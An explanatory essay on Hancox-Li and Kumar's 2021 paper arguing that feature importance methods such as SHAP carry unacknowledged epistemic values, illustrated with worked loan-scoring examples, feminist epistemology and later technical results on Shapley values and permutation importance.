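# Hancox-Li and Kumar on epistemic values in feature importance methods

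## Feature importance methods, feminist epistemology and the 2021 paper

A feature importance method scores how much each input to a machine-learning model influenced its output. An epistemic value is a quality people prize in knowledge or explanations, such as accuracy, simplicity or generality. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue that the popular methods carry such values, including a preference for rules that hold in every situation, and that the people who build and use the methods often fail to acknowledge this. To reveal these values, they drew on feminist epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how gender, and social position more broadly, affects what people know and whose word counts as knowledge. Leif Hancox-Li worked at the bank Capital One, and I. Elizabeth Kumar was a doctoral student at the University of Utah. They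 presented the paper in March 2021 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

### What the methods compute

Hancox-Li and Kumar define feature importance broadly, as any assignment of a number to each input feature of a learned model that stands for the feature's importance or influence. A feature is one input, such as a loan applicant's income. Suppose a lender rates applicants with this made-up model, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

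score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt + 2 × years in current job

An applicant with an income of 40, debts of 50 and seven years in the job scores 20 + 20 − 20 + 14 = 34. The lender turns down anyone who scores below 45, and the applicant asks why.

A feature importance method measures each feature's contribution against a baseline, which is a reference input or an average prediction. Say the average applicant has an income of 60, debts of 30 and five years in the job, and so scores 48. In a model this simple, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the baseline value, so income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10. SHAP, a widely used software package for computing feature importance, gives the same numbers for a model of this kind if its features are independent. But the lender could just as well compare this applicant with a typical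 approved customer, who has an income of 70, debts of 20 and seven years in the job, and scores 61.

| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with a typical approved customer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −15 |
| Debt | −8 | −12 |
| Years in job | +4 | 0 |
| Total | −14 | −27 |

Both columns are right, and both are for the same model and the same applicant. Seven years with one employer count in the applicant's favor in the first column and don't count at all in the second.

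These scores explain a single prediction. Other scores describe a whole model and can give quite a different impression. Take a second applicant with an income of 90, debts of 30 and four years in the job. Compared with the average applicant, the contributions are +15, 0 and −2. One way to get a whole-model score is to average the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. Over just these two applicants, that gives 12.5 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years in the job. Debt comes far behind income in the averaged list, even though it hurt the first applicant nearly as much. A regulator might reasonably want this list, but the first applicant would learn little from it.

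### Situated knowledge

Feminist epistemologists start from the observation that people always know things from some position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which looks like security to its owner and like a frustrating obstacle to a thief. Knowledge that reflects the knower's position in this way is called situated knowledge, and these philosophers are most interested in social positions, such as gender, race and class. According to the encyclopedia, they do not claim that "2+2=4" is gendered knowledge. Similarly, checking the arithmetic in the table above doesn't require a social theory, but the choice between its columns depends on what somebody wants to find out.

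Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, bases the idea on eyesight. A dog has few cells for color vision, an insect has compound eyes and a spy satellite has a camera, and each picks up some things and misses others. She calls the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere" the god trick. She objects to it as much over responsibility as over accuracy, because nobody in particular has to answer for a claim that comes from no particular place.

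Haraway rejected relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as every other. She thought it was a god trick too, "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally." She was writing partly against fellow critics of science who treated all scientific claims as moves in a power game, and she wanted to keep a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world."

The philosopher Sandra Harding worked out what such a commitment might require of researchers. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) asked how sexist assumptions could survive careful science. Repeating an experiment with different observers is a good way to catch values on which they differ, because the differences show up in their results, but it can't catch an assumption they all share. If the scientific community has shut out most of the people who would have noticed that assumption,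 it will enter the findings even when researchers follow the best procedures of the day. Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity," is to study the researchers as critically as they study their subject, and to begin from the lives of people the community has marginalized. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) separated objectivity from neutrality, arguing that neutrality gets in the way of objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a research project from the outset.

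On this view, claims can still be wrong. Harding wrote that the theory that women's wombs wander around their bodies when they take math courses is not "equally true as its denial," and she compared such disputes to the one between a flat earth and a round one. Hancox-Li and Kumar take from her the phrase "less false," meaning that we can rank views by how wrong they are even if we cannot call any of them the truth. A philosopher may well ask how one view can be less false than another without some notion of truth to measure both against, and the paper does not address this. The practical point still holds for feature importance. Suppose the lender credits the applicant with 4 points for years in the job and states that the baseline is the approved customer. Both have seven years, so the credit is a mistake, but people can show this only because the lender stated the baseline. If the lender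 gave a bar chart without a baseline, that would be a small god trick, and the applicant would have no way to dispute it.

Hancox-Li and Kumar also draw on two writers on how close a knower should get to the thing known. One is Evelyn Fox Keller, who wrote a biography of Barbara McClintock, the maize geneticist who discovered genetic elements that move within the genome. In Keller's account, McClintock succeeded because she was willing to blur the boundary between herself and her plants and had no stake in the idea that nature is passive. This left her freer to question the central dogma of molecular biology, a rule about which way information flows between genes and proteins.

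The McClintock example is contested. Comfort, in *The Real Point is Control*, found from archives and published papers that maize and bacterial geneticists accepted movable elements immediately, whereas in the popular version of McClintock's life her colleagues ignored the discovery for decades. Keller (2018), in *Pot-holes Everywhere*, described how the reception of her biography of McClintock changed after McClintock won a Nobel Prize. In July 2026, a talk at a history of science meeting, *Barbara McClintock (1902–1992)*, still contrasted Keller's reading with Comfort's. Comfort's finding is about how other scientists received the work, so Keller could be right about how McClintock did it. But one successful career is weak evidence that closeness to the plants produced the discovery.

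The other writer is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) is the paper's source for the idea of testing knowledge claims through dialogue. Hancox-Li and Kumar describe this as interacting with what you want to know about, rather than observing it from a distance, which is the usual ideal. Harding quotes Collins on why the dialogue has to cross group lines. Black feminist thought may begin with Black women intellectuals, Collins says, but it cannot flourish cut off from the experience of others. Dialogue suits the loan case better than the maize case, since applicants can respond. One of them might tell the lender that the "debt" in the file belongs to a former spouse, which the lender could not learn by examining the model.

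### The dispute over epistemic advantage

Standpoint epistemology goes further and holds that people with less power can be better placed to know some things about the world. In its mild forms the claim is ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of auto mechanics, who know better than their customers what is wrong with a car. The political form goes back to Hegel, who thought the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side, and to Marx, who said something similar about workers and capitalism. Subordinate people have an interest in finding out whom an arrangement serves. They also have to understand the world of the people above them to get by, and the reverse is seldom true. Harding borrows an illustration from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, in which women who cook, clean and care for others free men to do abstract work, and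 the better they do this work, the less the men notice that it is work.

In the loan model, the lender sees that income has the largest negative score and advises the applicant to earn more. The applicant knows that the only way to raise their income from 40 to 50 is to change employers. That adds 5 points for income but removes 14 for years in the job, so the score drops from 34 to 25. Somebody who has had to live on that income is likely to see the problem at once, while a developer who looks at one feature at a time could easily miss it. But the applicant has no special insight into the formula's weights, which the developer can look up.

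The main objection comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that standpoint theory has no noncircular way to decide which standpoints deserve privilege. To say which group sees society most clearly, you need an account of how society works, and that account itself comes from some standpoint. Another difficulty, raised by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is that race, gender and other inequalities intersect in complex ways, so there is no single position from which all women understand their oppression.

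Standpoint theorists have mostly replied by narrowing their claim to an advantage that some people sometimes have on particular problems. In Harding's version, marginalized lives provide research questions rather than answers, and anyone can learn to start from those questions. She points out that Hegel was not a slave, though he analyzed the relation between master and slave from the slave's position. Belonging to a group does not guarantee the insight either. Keller (1982) had already argued in *Feminism and Science* that having women in medical research would not by itself correct its biases, because outsiders readily absorb the values of a world they hope to join. Haraway warned against romanticizing the view from below, which she called hard to learn and never "innocent." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alison Wylie reported a consensus in 2003 that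 no standpoint is automatically privileged and that the members of a group need not think alike.

I would not call that a full answer to Longino, and the report of a consensus does not make it one.

The circularity is less of a problem when the question is a particular one, though, because anyone can do the calculations for the job change, whatever they believe about who oppresses whom. It remains a problem for the broader claim that the oppressed see society as a whole more accurately.

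Hancox-Li and Kumar mostly need the modest version. They report that "some argue" the strong claim, but they themselves write that the viewpoints of the marginalized "may" have a critical edge. They add that machine-learning practitioners are an unrepresentative group, and conclude that we should be wary when practitioners declare a method universally better. That is a fair reason to check such a declaration, but it does not show that any given declaration is false.

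### How the authors came to the question

A year earlier, *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li 2020) had approached the subject from the philosophy of science. It asked whether explanations should be robust, meaning that several at least partly independent methods produce the same one. Different methods often produce different explanations. Hancox-Li cites experiments by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola in which very slight changes to a model's inputs left its predictions stable but often drastically changed the explanations from two popular methods. Explanations can also differ because of the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well but suggest different explanations. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin found this in data on criminal reoffending, where, among almost equally accurate models, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal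 history.

For Hancox-Li, whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that fits only one model is enough for someone who just wants to check that model's mathematics. But robustness is desirable to the extent that we want to learn about real patterns in the world, because agreement between independent methods is evidence that a pattern is real. If three fully independent methods each have a one in five chance of misleading us, the chance that all three do is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. Methods that share the same data are rarely that independent, though, and Hancox-Li grants that independence is a complex question.

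The paper also describes a moral hazard. A company with a hundred equally accurate models can pick the one whose explanation makes race look unimportant, and a rejected customer will probably take that explanation as a justification for the decision.

The 2020 and 2021 papers agree on disclosure, although the first treats disagreement between explanations as a warning sign and the second asks for more plurality. Hancox-Li already thought that looking for a single set of requirements for all explanations was probably "a fool's errand," and objected to giving people one explanation without telling them that others would have served as well.

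Kumar came from data science and mathematics, and had been studying the mathematical limits of existing explanation methods. In a 2021 interview with the AI company Arthur, which had just made Kumar a research fellow, Kumar said the prizewinning FAccT paper grew out of reading what feminist scholars think about objectivity in science. Kumar connected this reading with having noticed that many explainable AI researchers seemed to be looking for the one correct metric that would describe a model perfectly. Kumar preferred to use many metrics, and to explain not only the algorithm but also who trained the model, how they collected the data and what they were trying to achieve. The paper's acknowledgements also credit discussions in a seminar on research paradigms led by the computer scientist Miriah Meyer.

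### What the paper claims

Hancox-Li and Kumar's thesis has two distinct parts. The first is that a number of popular methods contain values that go against the pluralistic, contextual and interactive view of knowledge that many feminist epistemologists defend. The second is that the creators and users of these methods often do not acknowledge this partiality. They write that the existence of such values "is not problematic in itself" unless one believes in a "view from nowhere," the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a view free of any particular perspective. They also say explicitly that the popular methods are not useless.

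Hancox-Li and Kumar object that papers introducing a new method tend to list its desirable properties without saying for whom, or for what purpose, they are desirable. They think this matters more in machine learning than in much of natural science, because the value of an explanation of a model depends so much on its practical use. A list of influential features may help a data scientist decide which inputs to keep, but be no help to a rejected applicant who cannot change any of them.

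A reader can accept the second part of the thesis without accepting much feminist philosophy, because it relies only on the premise that explanations serve different people for different purposes, which few researchers would deny. The first part relies on more, because a method's conflict with feminist values is a reason to change the method only for someone who shares those values or can see from a particular case that ignoring them leads to worse explanations.

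## Why the authors distrust universal axioms and additive scores

Hancox-Li and Kumar's main example of a preference for universal rules is the use of axioms. An axiom here is a property that researchers require of every explanation before looking at any particular model or user. Hancox-Li and Kumar also think one common axiom, additivity, fits some models much better than others.

### From a list of properties to a single method

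Researchers who take the axiomatic approach list properties that a good explanation should have. They then prove that some method has them all and, if they can, that no other method does. They offer this uniqueness as a reason to use the method.

SHAP is the best-known example. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the players join one at a time. Each player's share is what that player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the formula for player i as:

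φᵢ = (1/N!) × the sum, over all N! orders, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the number of players, S is the set of players who come before i in a given order, and v(S) is what that set would win without the others. In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep the applicant's own values. The software has to replace the other values, for example with a fixed baseline or values from other people in the data. Twenty features make about a million possible sets, so the software often estimates the scores instead of computing them exactly.

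Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two players who add the same amount to every team get the same share.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the players play two games, each player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

The requirement that shares add up to the total is additivity. (Game theorists confusingly use that word for the axiom about two games.) Hancox-Li and Kumar discuss it under two of its names. Completeness requires that

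f(x) = f(x′) + φ₁ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the prediction and f(x′) is the output for the baseline input. Local accuracy requires that

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁h₁(x) + … + φₙhₙ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The two are the same if φ₀ = f(x′) and every feature is present. For the applicant who scored 34 against an average of 48, the contributions of −10, −8 and +4 make up exactly the difference.

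Hancox-Li and Kumar point out that even game theorists doubted some of Shapley's axioms, calling them "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent." As Kumar and colleagues make clear, those remarks are about the axiom on two games, so they are not evidence against completeness. They do weaken the argument from uniqueness, because other rules qualify without that axiom. One such rule gives nothing to features that never matter and splits the total equally among the rest. It would give about −4.7 each to the applicant's income, debt and years in the job, even though the years in the job helped. Nobody is likely to want that explanation, which supports the axiom, at least for a model that is itself a sum.

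### Two lenders with the same scores

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, meaning approval, if an applicant has both a stable job and enough income, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is 0 for both features, and the applicant has both. Whichever feature is added first raises the output by 0, and the second raises it by 1, so each feature scores 0.5 on average across the two orders. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but removing either feature lowers the output by 1.

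A second lender uses the formula 0.5 × job + 0.5 × income. The scores are again 0.5 and 0.5, but removing the job lowers the output by only 0.5. Both lenders would give the same explanation to an applicant thinking of leaving a job, but only the second lender's would be a good guide to the consequences.

Integrated Gradients, another popular method, has the same problem as SHAP. It adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along the straight path from the baseline to the applicant. If the first lender computes its output as job × income, Integrated Gradients also gives each feature a score of 0.5.

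A measure called faithfulness does separate the two lenders. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed taking a subset of the features, adding up their scores, and then replacing those features with baseline values to see how far the output falls. Faithfulness is the correlation between the summed scores and the falls, over many subsets. For the two lenders, the full set of subsets is small enough to write out:

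| Features replaced by the baseline | Sum of their scores | Fall in output, first lender | Fall in output, second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is about 0.82 for the first lender and 1 for the second. The first is lower because one number per feature can't express that neither condition has any effect without the other. Shapley's way of dividing the credit isn't the cause, since no other pair of scores would give a higher correlation for the first lender's model.

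Hancox-Li and Kumar make two slips in their account of faithfulness, though neither affects their argument. Their printed definition replaces the features outside the subset, when it should replace those inside. This reverses the sign, so the two lenders would get −0.82 and −1. Bhatt and colleagues replace the features inside, and so do Hancox-Li and Kumar when they discuss linear models a few lines later. They also write that a perfect score implies completeness, which is true only up to a constant factor. If the second lender doubled both scores to 1, the correlation would still be perfect, but the scores would sum to 2 when the output had changed by 1.

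### Whose intuition?

The creators of these methods often justify their axioms as "intuitive." Hancox-Li and Kumar trace the intuition to linear models with independent features. In a linear model, a feature's score is exactly how much the output would change if that feature alone returned to its baseline. People who have learned to read scores this way will misread them when a model's features interact, and data scientists often choose complex models because they capture interactions. Additivity is also meant to make explanations easier to understand, but Hancox-Li and Kumar say it only appears to do so when the model does not behave additively. They warn that this appearance may give data scientists enough false confidence to deploy a model too early.

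Hancox-Li and Kumar overstate one point. They write that additivity axioms impose an ideal that "does not hold in the real world," but the first lender's scores do sum to 1, and Shapley values sum correctly for any model. The problem is inferring from a feature's score what would happen without that feature. Some people don't need that inference. If the lender bought its job records from one firm and its income records from another, and wanted to divide a fee between them, equal shares might be fair. This supports their complaint that researchers present additivity as desirable without asking what the scores are for.

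Hancox-Li and Kumar's evidence that researchers have universal ambitions is mixed. They quote the creators of SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who were encouraged that "common principles about model interpretation" could inform later methods. That is a fairly mild hope, well short of claiming that one explanation suits everybody. The uniqueness argument is better evidence. A method's being the only one with certain properties is a reason to use it only if the reader wants those properties, and the proof is the same for every reader.

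Hancox-Li and Kumar acknowledge that axioms have an advantage, a point they take from the Integrated Gradients paper. When an explanation looks wrong, it is often unclear whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Suppose a lender's explanation gives a nonzero score to an applicant's birthplace. If the method provably gives zero to any feature that never changes the output, the model must be using birthplace, and the lender can't blame the method. User testing would not give that assurance, because people may reject an accurate explanation of a bad model.

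Axioms have another advantage, which Hancox-Li and Kumar pass over when they say that a rigorous-looking procedure hides the choice of values. Because researchers have to write an axiom down, anyone can test it against a case like the two lenders, which makes it much easier to challenge than an unwritten preference.

The argument so far combines a technical criticism with a claim about values. The criticism is that additive scores mislead people about non-additive models, and the claim is that researchers favor universality and mathematical neatness without acknowledging it. Support for the technical criticism is much easier to find.

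### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

A year before the FAccT paper, Kumar and colleagues had argued that Shapley values are a poor general solution to the problem of feature importance. One of their mathematical objections, about how to fill in removed features when features are correlated, belongs to a separate dispute. Another is that somebody has to decide what counts as a feature. Suppose the first lender's file lists income twice, as a monthly and a yearly figure, and the method treats knowing one as knowing both. The three features can be added in six orders, and in four of them at least one income figure comes before the job, so the job adds 1. The job's score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the two income figures get 1/6 each. The job now looks twice as important as the two income figures combined, although the lender's decisions have not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that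 two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if only one of them counted a stand-in for a sensitive feature.

They also generalize the first lender's problem. If a model multiplies together independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. But raising the small input by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising the large one by 1 adds only 0.1.

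Hancox-Li and Kumar base their other objections on why people want explanations. Following Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, they distinguish three motives: respect for the person, help in getting a different result, and a chance to debate whether the rules are justified.

On respect, they draw on social science research suggesting that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP can be read as explaining why a prediction differs from the average, but the average may be an output that nobody receives, such as 0.4 if the first lender approves 40 percent of applicants. They also use an example about beetles that grow long wings if they live at certain temperatures and carry either of two mutations. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, people explaining the long wings prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Shapley's rule gives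 a beetle with one mutation 0.5 for the temperature and 0.5 for the mutation. Somebody comparing two beetles from the same warm tank would want to hear about the mutation, so the right explanation depends on the comparison, and an average over all comparisons may not be useful to anyone.

They give an example that matters to people who want a different result. The model has one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature scores +2. That person might well conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is the maximum, and at x = 2 the output falls to 1.

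In discussing the debate about rules, Hancox-Li and Kumar cite fieldwork by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuitions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values may inform an investigation into bias or data errors but don't directly answer questions about either.

The mathematical objections support only the technical criticism. The human-centered objections come closer to supporting the claim about values, because they show that a method can have all its promised properties and still fail a person with a particular purpose. But they give no evidence about what the methods' designers valued or whether they admitted it.

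### Results since 2021

Some of the same researchers later measured what Shapley values leave out. *Shapley Residuals* (2021), by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, compares the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When every input is 1, both models output 3 and every feature has a Shapley value of 1. But raising x₂ to 2 lifts the first output to 4 and the second to 5. Their algorithm lists what a feature adds to every possible combination of the others, finds the closest match that an additive pattern allows, and reports the difference, called the residual. The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount whatever else is present. It is therefore zero for the lender that adds the conditions up, while for the lender that requires both conditions, each feature's residual is half as large as its list of contributions.

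They also describe an invented admissions model, g + d − 2dg, which admits applicants with a positive output. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. In department 1, a woman gets an output of 0 and is rejected, while a man gets 2 and is admitted. Yet if both features average zero, the woman's explanation gives gender a score of 0, because its effect alone (+1) and its effect once the department is known (−1) cancel out. Similar cancellation occurred with real data on office occupancy. For one light reading at one hour, knowing the light level raised the predicted chance of occupancy by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known, for an average near zero.

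*Shapley Residuals* therefore strongly supports the technical criticism. It gives less support to the claim about values, because its remedy is more mathematics, in the form of a warning number for each score. The paper says that people may also find the residuals hard to interpret, and it recommends studying this. Computing the residuals is practical only for up to 20 or 30 features.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result. If a lender's model uses only income, completeness fixes the score as the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline. With an output of 34 at the applicant's income of 40 and 48 at a baseline of 60, the score is −14. In one model, the output rises steadily between those incomes, reaching 37.5 at an income of 45. In another, it first falls to 30 at an income of 45,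 then climbs to 48. The score is −14 in both, but a small raise helps the applicant in the first model and hurts them in the second.

The theorem covers any method that is complete and also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. If the models are as flexible as neural networks usually are, a user who sees only the scores has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to small changes in that feature at all. The result doesn't apply to linear models, so it doesn't affect the lender in the first example, whose model uses simple weights.

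A guarantee has to cover even contrived models that nobody would train. To test more realistic models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five standard data tables and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method worked well on images. The researchers advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly, for example by changing a feature many times and watching the output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90 percent of cases in which a model responds to any of ten features.

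That advice is close to Hancox-Li and Kumar's demand that researchers say what an explanation is for. But Bilodeau and colleagues reached it by proving theorems, and they next want methods with better guarantees. They confirm the technical criticism while working in a style that Hancox-Li and Kumar distrust.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with logic-based explanations, which consist of a smallest set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. An applicant with both a job and an income would learn that the two together secure the loan, and an applicant with neither would learn that lacking either one is enough for a rejection. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 don't show this. But the criticism is again technical and replaces one formal standard with another.

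In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature in order without ties, not that the scores sum to a total. The reason is the Rashomon effect: retraining can produce an equally good model that relies on a different one of the correlated features, so a ranking faithful to the model has to change. They found such instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more models and report ties. The result is technical, and they say explicitly that it is not a criticism of SHAP. It doesn't determine whether to describe one model accurately or give an answer that survives retraining, so somebody still has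 to choose.

The closest support for the claim about values came from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026), which showed that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the lender that requires both conditions explains an approval by naming only the stable job. Comprehensiveness, one of these tests, measures how far the output falls without the named feature. It falls by 1, the best possible result. Sufficiency, another of the tests, measures how far the output falls if only the named feature remains. It also falls by 1, but on this test that is the worst possible result.

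Shanklin and colleagues argue that people need explanatory, institutional and normative reasons for choosing between such tests, because the choice is not a neutral matter of measurement. Hancox-Li and Kumar said nearly the same about axioms, but this argument doesn't depend on feminist epistemology. It also gives more weight to the idea that a setting can narrow the options. US lenders who deny credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons. The legal setting justified some of the choices built into the procedure and left others open.

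## Prediction, correlated data and ready-made software

Statisticians were scoring features long before SHAP. Hancox-Li and Kumar trace the modern practice to the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), along with the view that models should be judged mainly by their predictive accuracy. They think the field adopted that view for both social and scientific reasons.

### Importance as lost accuracy

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a model of how nature produced the data and then estimates its parameters. The other treats nature as a black box and accepts any algorithm that predicts its outputs well. Breiman belonged to the second group and defined importance accordingly, writing that a feature "might be considered important if deleting it seriously affects prediction accuracy."

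In practice he shuffled features instead of deleting them. Suppose a lender's model misjudges 10 out of 100 past borrowers. The lender then shuffles the income column, so that each borrower has somebody else's income, and the same model misjudges 25. The increase of 15 errors is the permutation importance of income.

Breiman had a reason to prefer shuffling a feature to deleting it. In his data on 155 hepatitis patients, two of the 19 features were so closely related that either could stand in for the other. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 14.3 percent of patients when it had only one of the two, and did no better with both. Deleting either feature makes it look unimportant because the forest can still use the other, but shuffling identified both as important.

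The choice of method can change the answer a lot. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, which both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the outcome is always equal to x₁ and the model has learned this, so that f = x₁ and the model makes no errors. There are several ways to take x₁ away:

| What happens to x₁ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
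| Nothing | 0 |
| Shuffle it freely | 2 |
| Shuffle only the part that x₂ cannot predict | 0.72 |
| Delete it and retrain the model on x₂ | 0.36 |

Free shuffling gives a larger error than deleting both features and always guessing the average, which would give an error of 1, because the model uses false, shuffled incomes in the same way as true ones.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) objected that shuffling also creates unrealistic inputs. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and the importance score depends partly on those predictions.

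Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data with ten features whose true weights they knew. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models ranked the features correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common. More data eliminated the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

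Shuffling is still widely adopted despite the criticism, according to Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026). In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, they give their own examples of impossible data, such as retired children. One of their remedies is to convert the data to a bell-curve scale, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only what is left over. The conversion keeps every value within the observed range. This method roughly matches the third row of the table.

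The rows are relevant to different questions. A lender deciding whether to stop collecting income data should look at the last row, because the lender would retrain the model anyway. An auditor who wants to know how much the existing model relies on income would learn little from retraining it. Breiman doesn't state which of these purposes his definition is for, which supports Hancox-Li and Kumar's general complaint about unstated purposes.

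### What the history can show

Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that accuracy became the leading virtue through contingent circumstances, including Breiman's stature and his years of contract work for the US government, where results mattered more than understanding. They suggest that discussions of feature importance might be more pluralistic today without these circumstances.

This may all be true, but it wouldn't show that the emphasis on accuracy is a mistake, since people can come to a sound view for accidental reasons. Feminist epistemology also came out of particular circumstances, and feminist epistemologists would rightly object if somebody treated that as a refutation. Breiman gave an argument that anyone can assess without knowing who paid for his research. Logistic regression, the standard method, misclassified 17.4 percent of the hepatitis patients, while the random forest misclassified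 12.3 percent. Predicting that everyone would survive would have misclassified 20.6 percent. A model that does only slightly better than that has learned little about the disease, so its list of important features deserves little trust.

The history can show that the field's agreement on accuracy is weak evidence for valuing accuracy, if people agreed for reasons unrelated to its merits. It also shows that there were alternatives. In a published reply to Breiman, the statistician Brad Efron wrote that prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient, and asked in what sense the hepatitis features were "important". Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company, replied that its clients insisted on models they could interpret, and that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve the models before they were used.

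Hancox-Li and Kumar are a little unfair to Breiman. They quote him as saying that the goal is accurate information rather than interpretability, which is "a secondary goal that can be finessed," but this combines two passages about twenty pages apart. The remark about finessing comes from his reply to Hoadley and concerns stock prediction and credit rating, where he thought accuracy had priority. Hancox-Li and Kumar also say that he never worked toward a satisfactory theoretical definition of importance, but leave out that he called this a problem that "begs for research." And he told statisticians to be "open to using a wide variety of tools," which is hard to reconcile with the anti-pluralism they find in him.

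Hancox-Li and Kumar's best historical point is the narrower one that Breiman could simulate removing a feature because he never intended to remove it. Hooker and Mentch found fault with exactly this simulation, so the method's origin helps explain a defect that others had demonstrated independently. But the origin is only part of the explanation, since Breiman also had to deal with features that can stand in for one another.

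### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP has a similar problem with correlated features. To compute a Shapley value, the software must fill in values for the features it has removed. It can draw them from an interventional distribution, which ignores their correlation with the remaining features, much as shuffling does, or from an observational distribution, which preserves that correlation. Many researchers call these the marginal and conditional distributions.

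Take the model f = x₁ again, with a correlation of 0.8, and an applicant for whom x₁ = x₂ = 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. If the software knows only x₁, it expects a prediction of 1 in both versions. If it knows only x₂, the interventional version expects 0, because it ignores what x₂ suggests about x₁. The observational version expects 0.8. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives:

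| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Observational | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 | ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 |

Both rows add up to 1, as additivity requires, but the observational version gives 40 percent of the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If x₂ rises to 2 while x₁ stays at 1, the prediction is still 1, but the observational scores become 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

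In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a similar example to argue that observational scores are flawed. Their opponents reply that interventional scores, like Breiman's shuffling, depend on the model's outputs for people who could not exist.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), a team that included SHAP's creators, tried to settle the dispute in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by matching each kind of score to a purpose. They recommended interventional scores for explaining a particular model and observational scores for learning about the world. They also pointed out that crediting a feature the model doesn't use may be useful. A lender may leave a sensitive feature out of a model that still relies on it indirectly, through correlated features, and observational scores can reveal this.

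To illustrate the case for interventional scores, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by one kind of score, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking.

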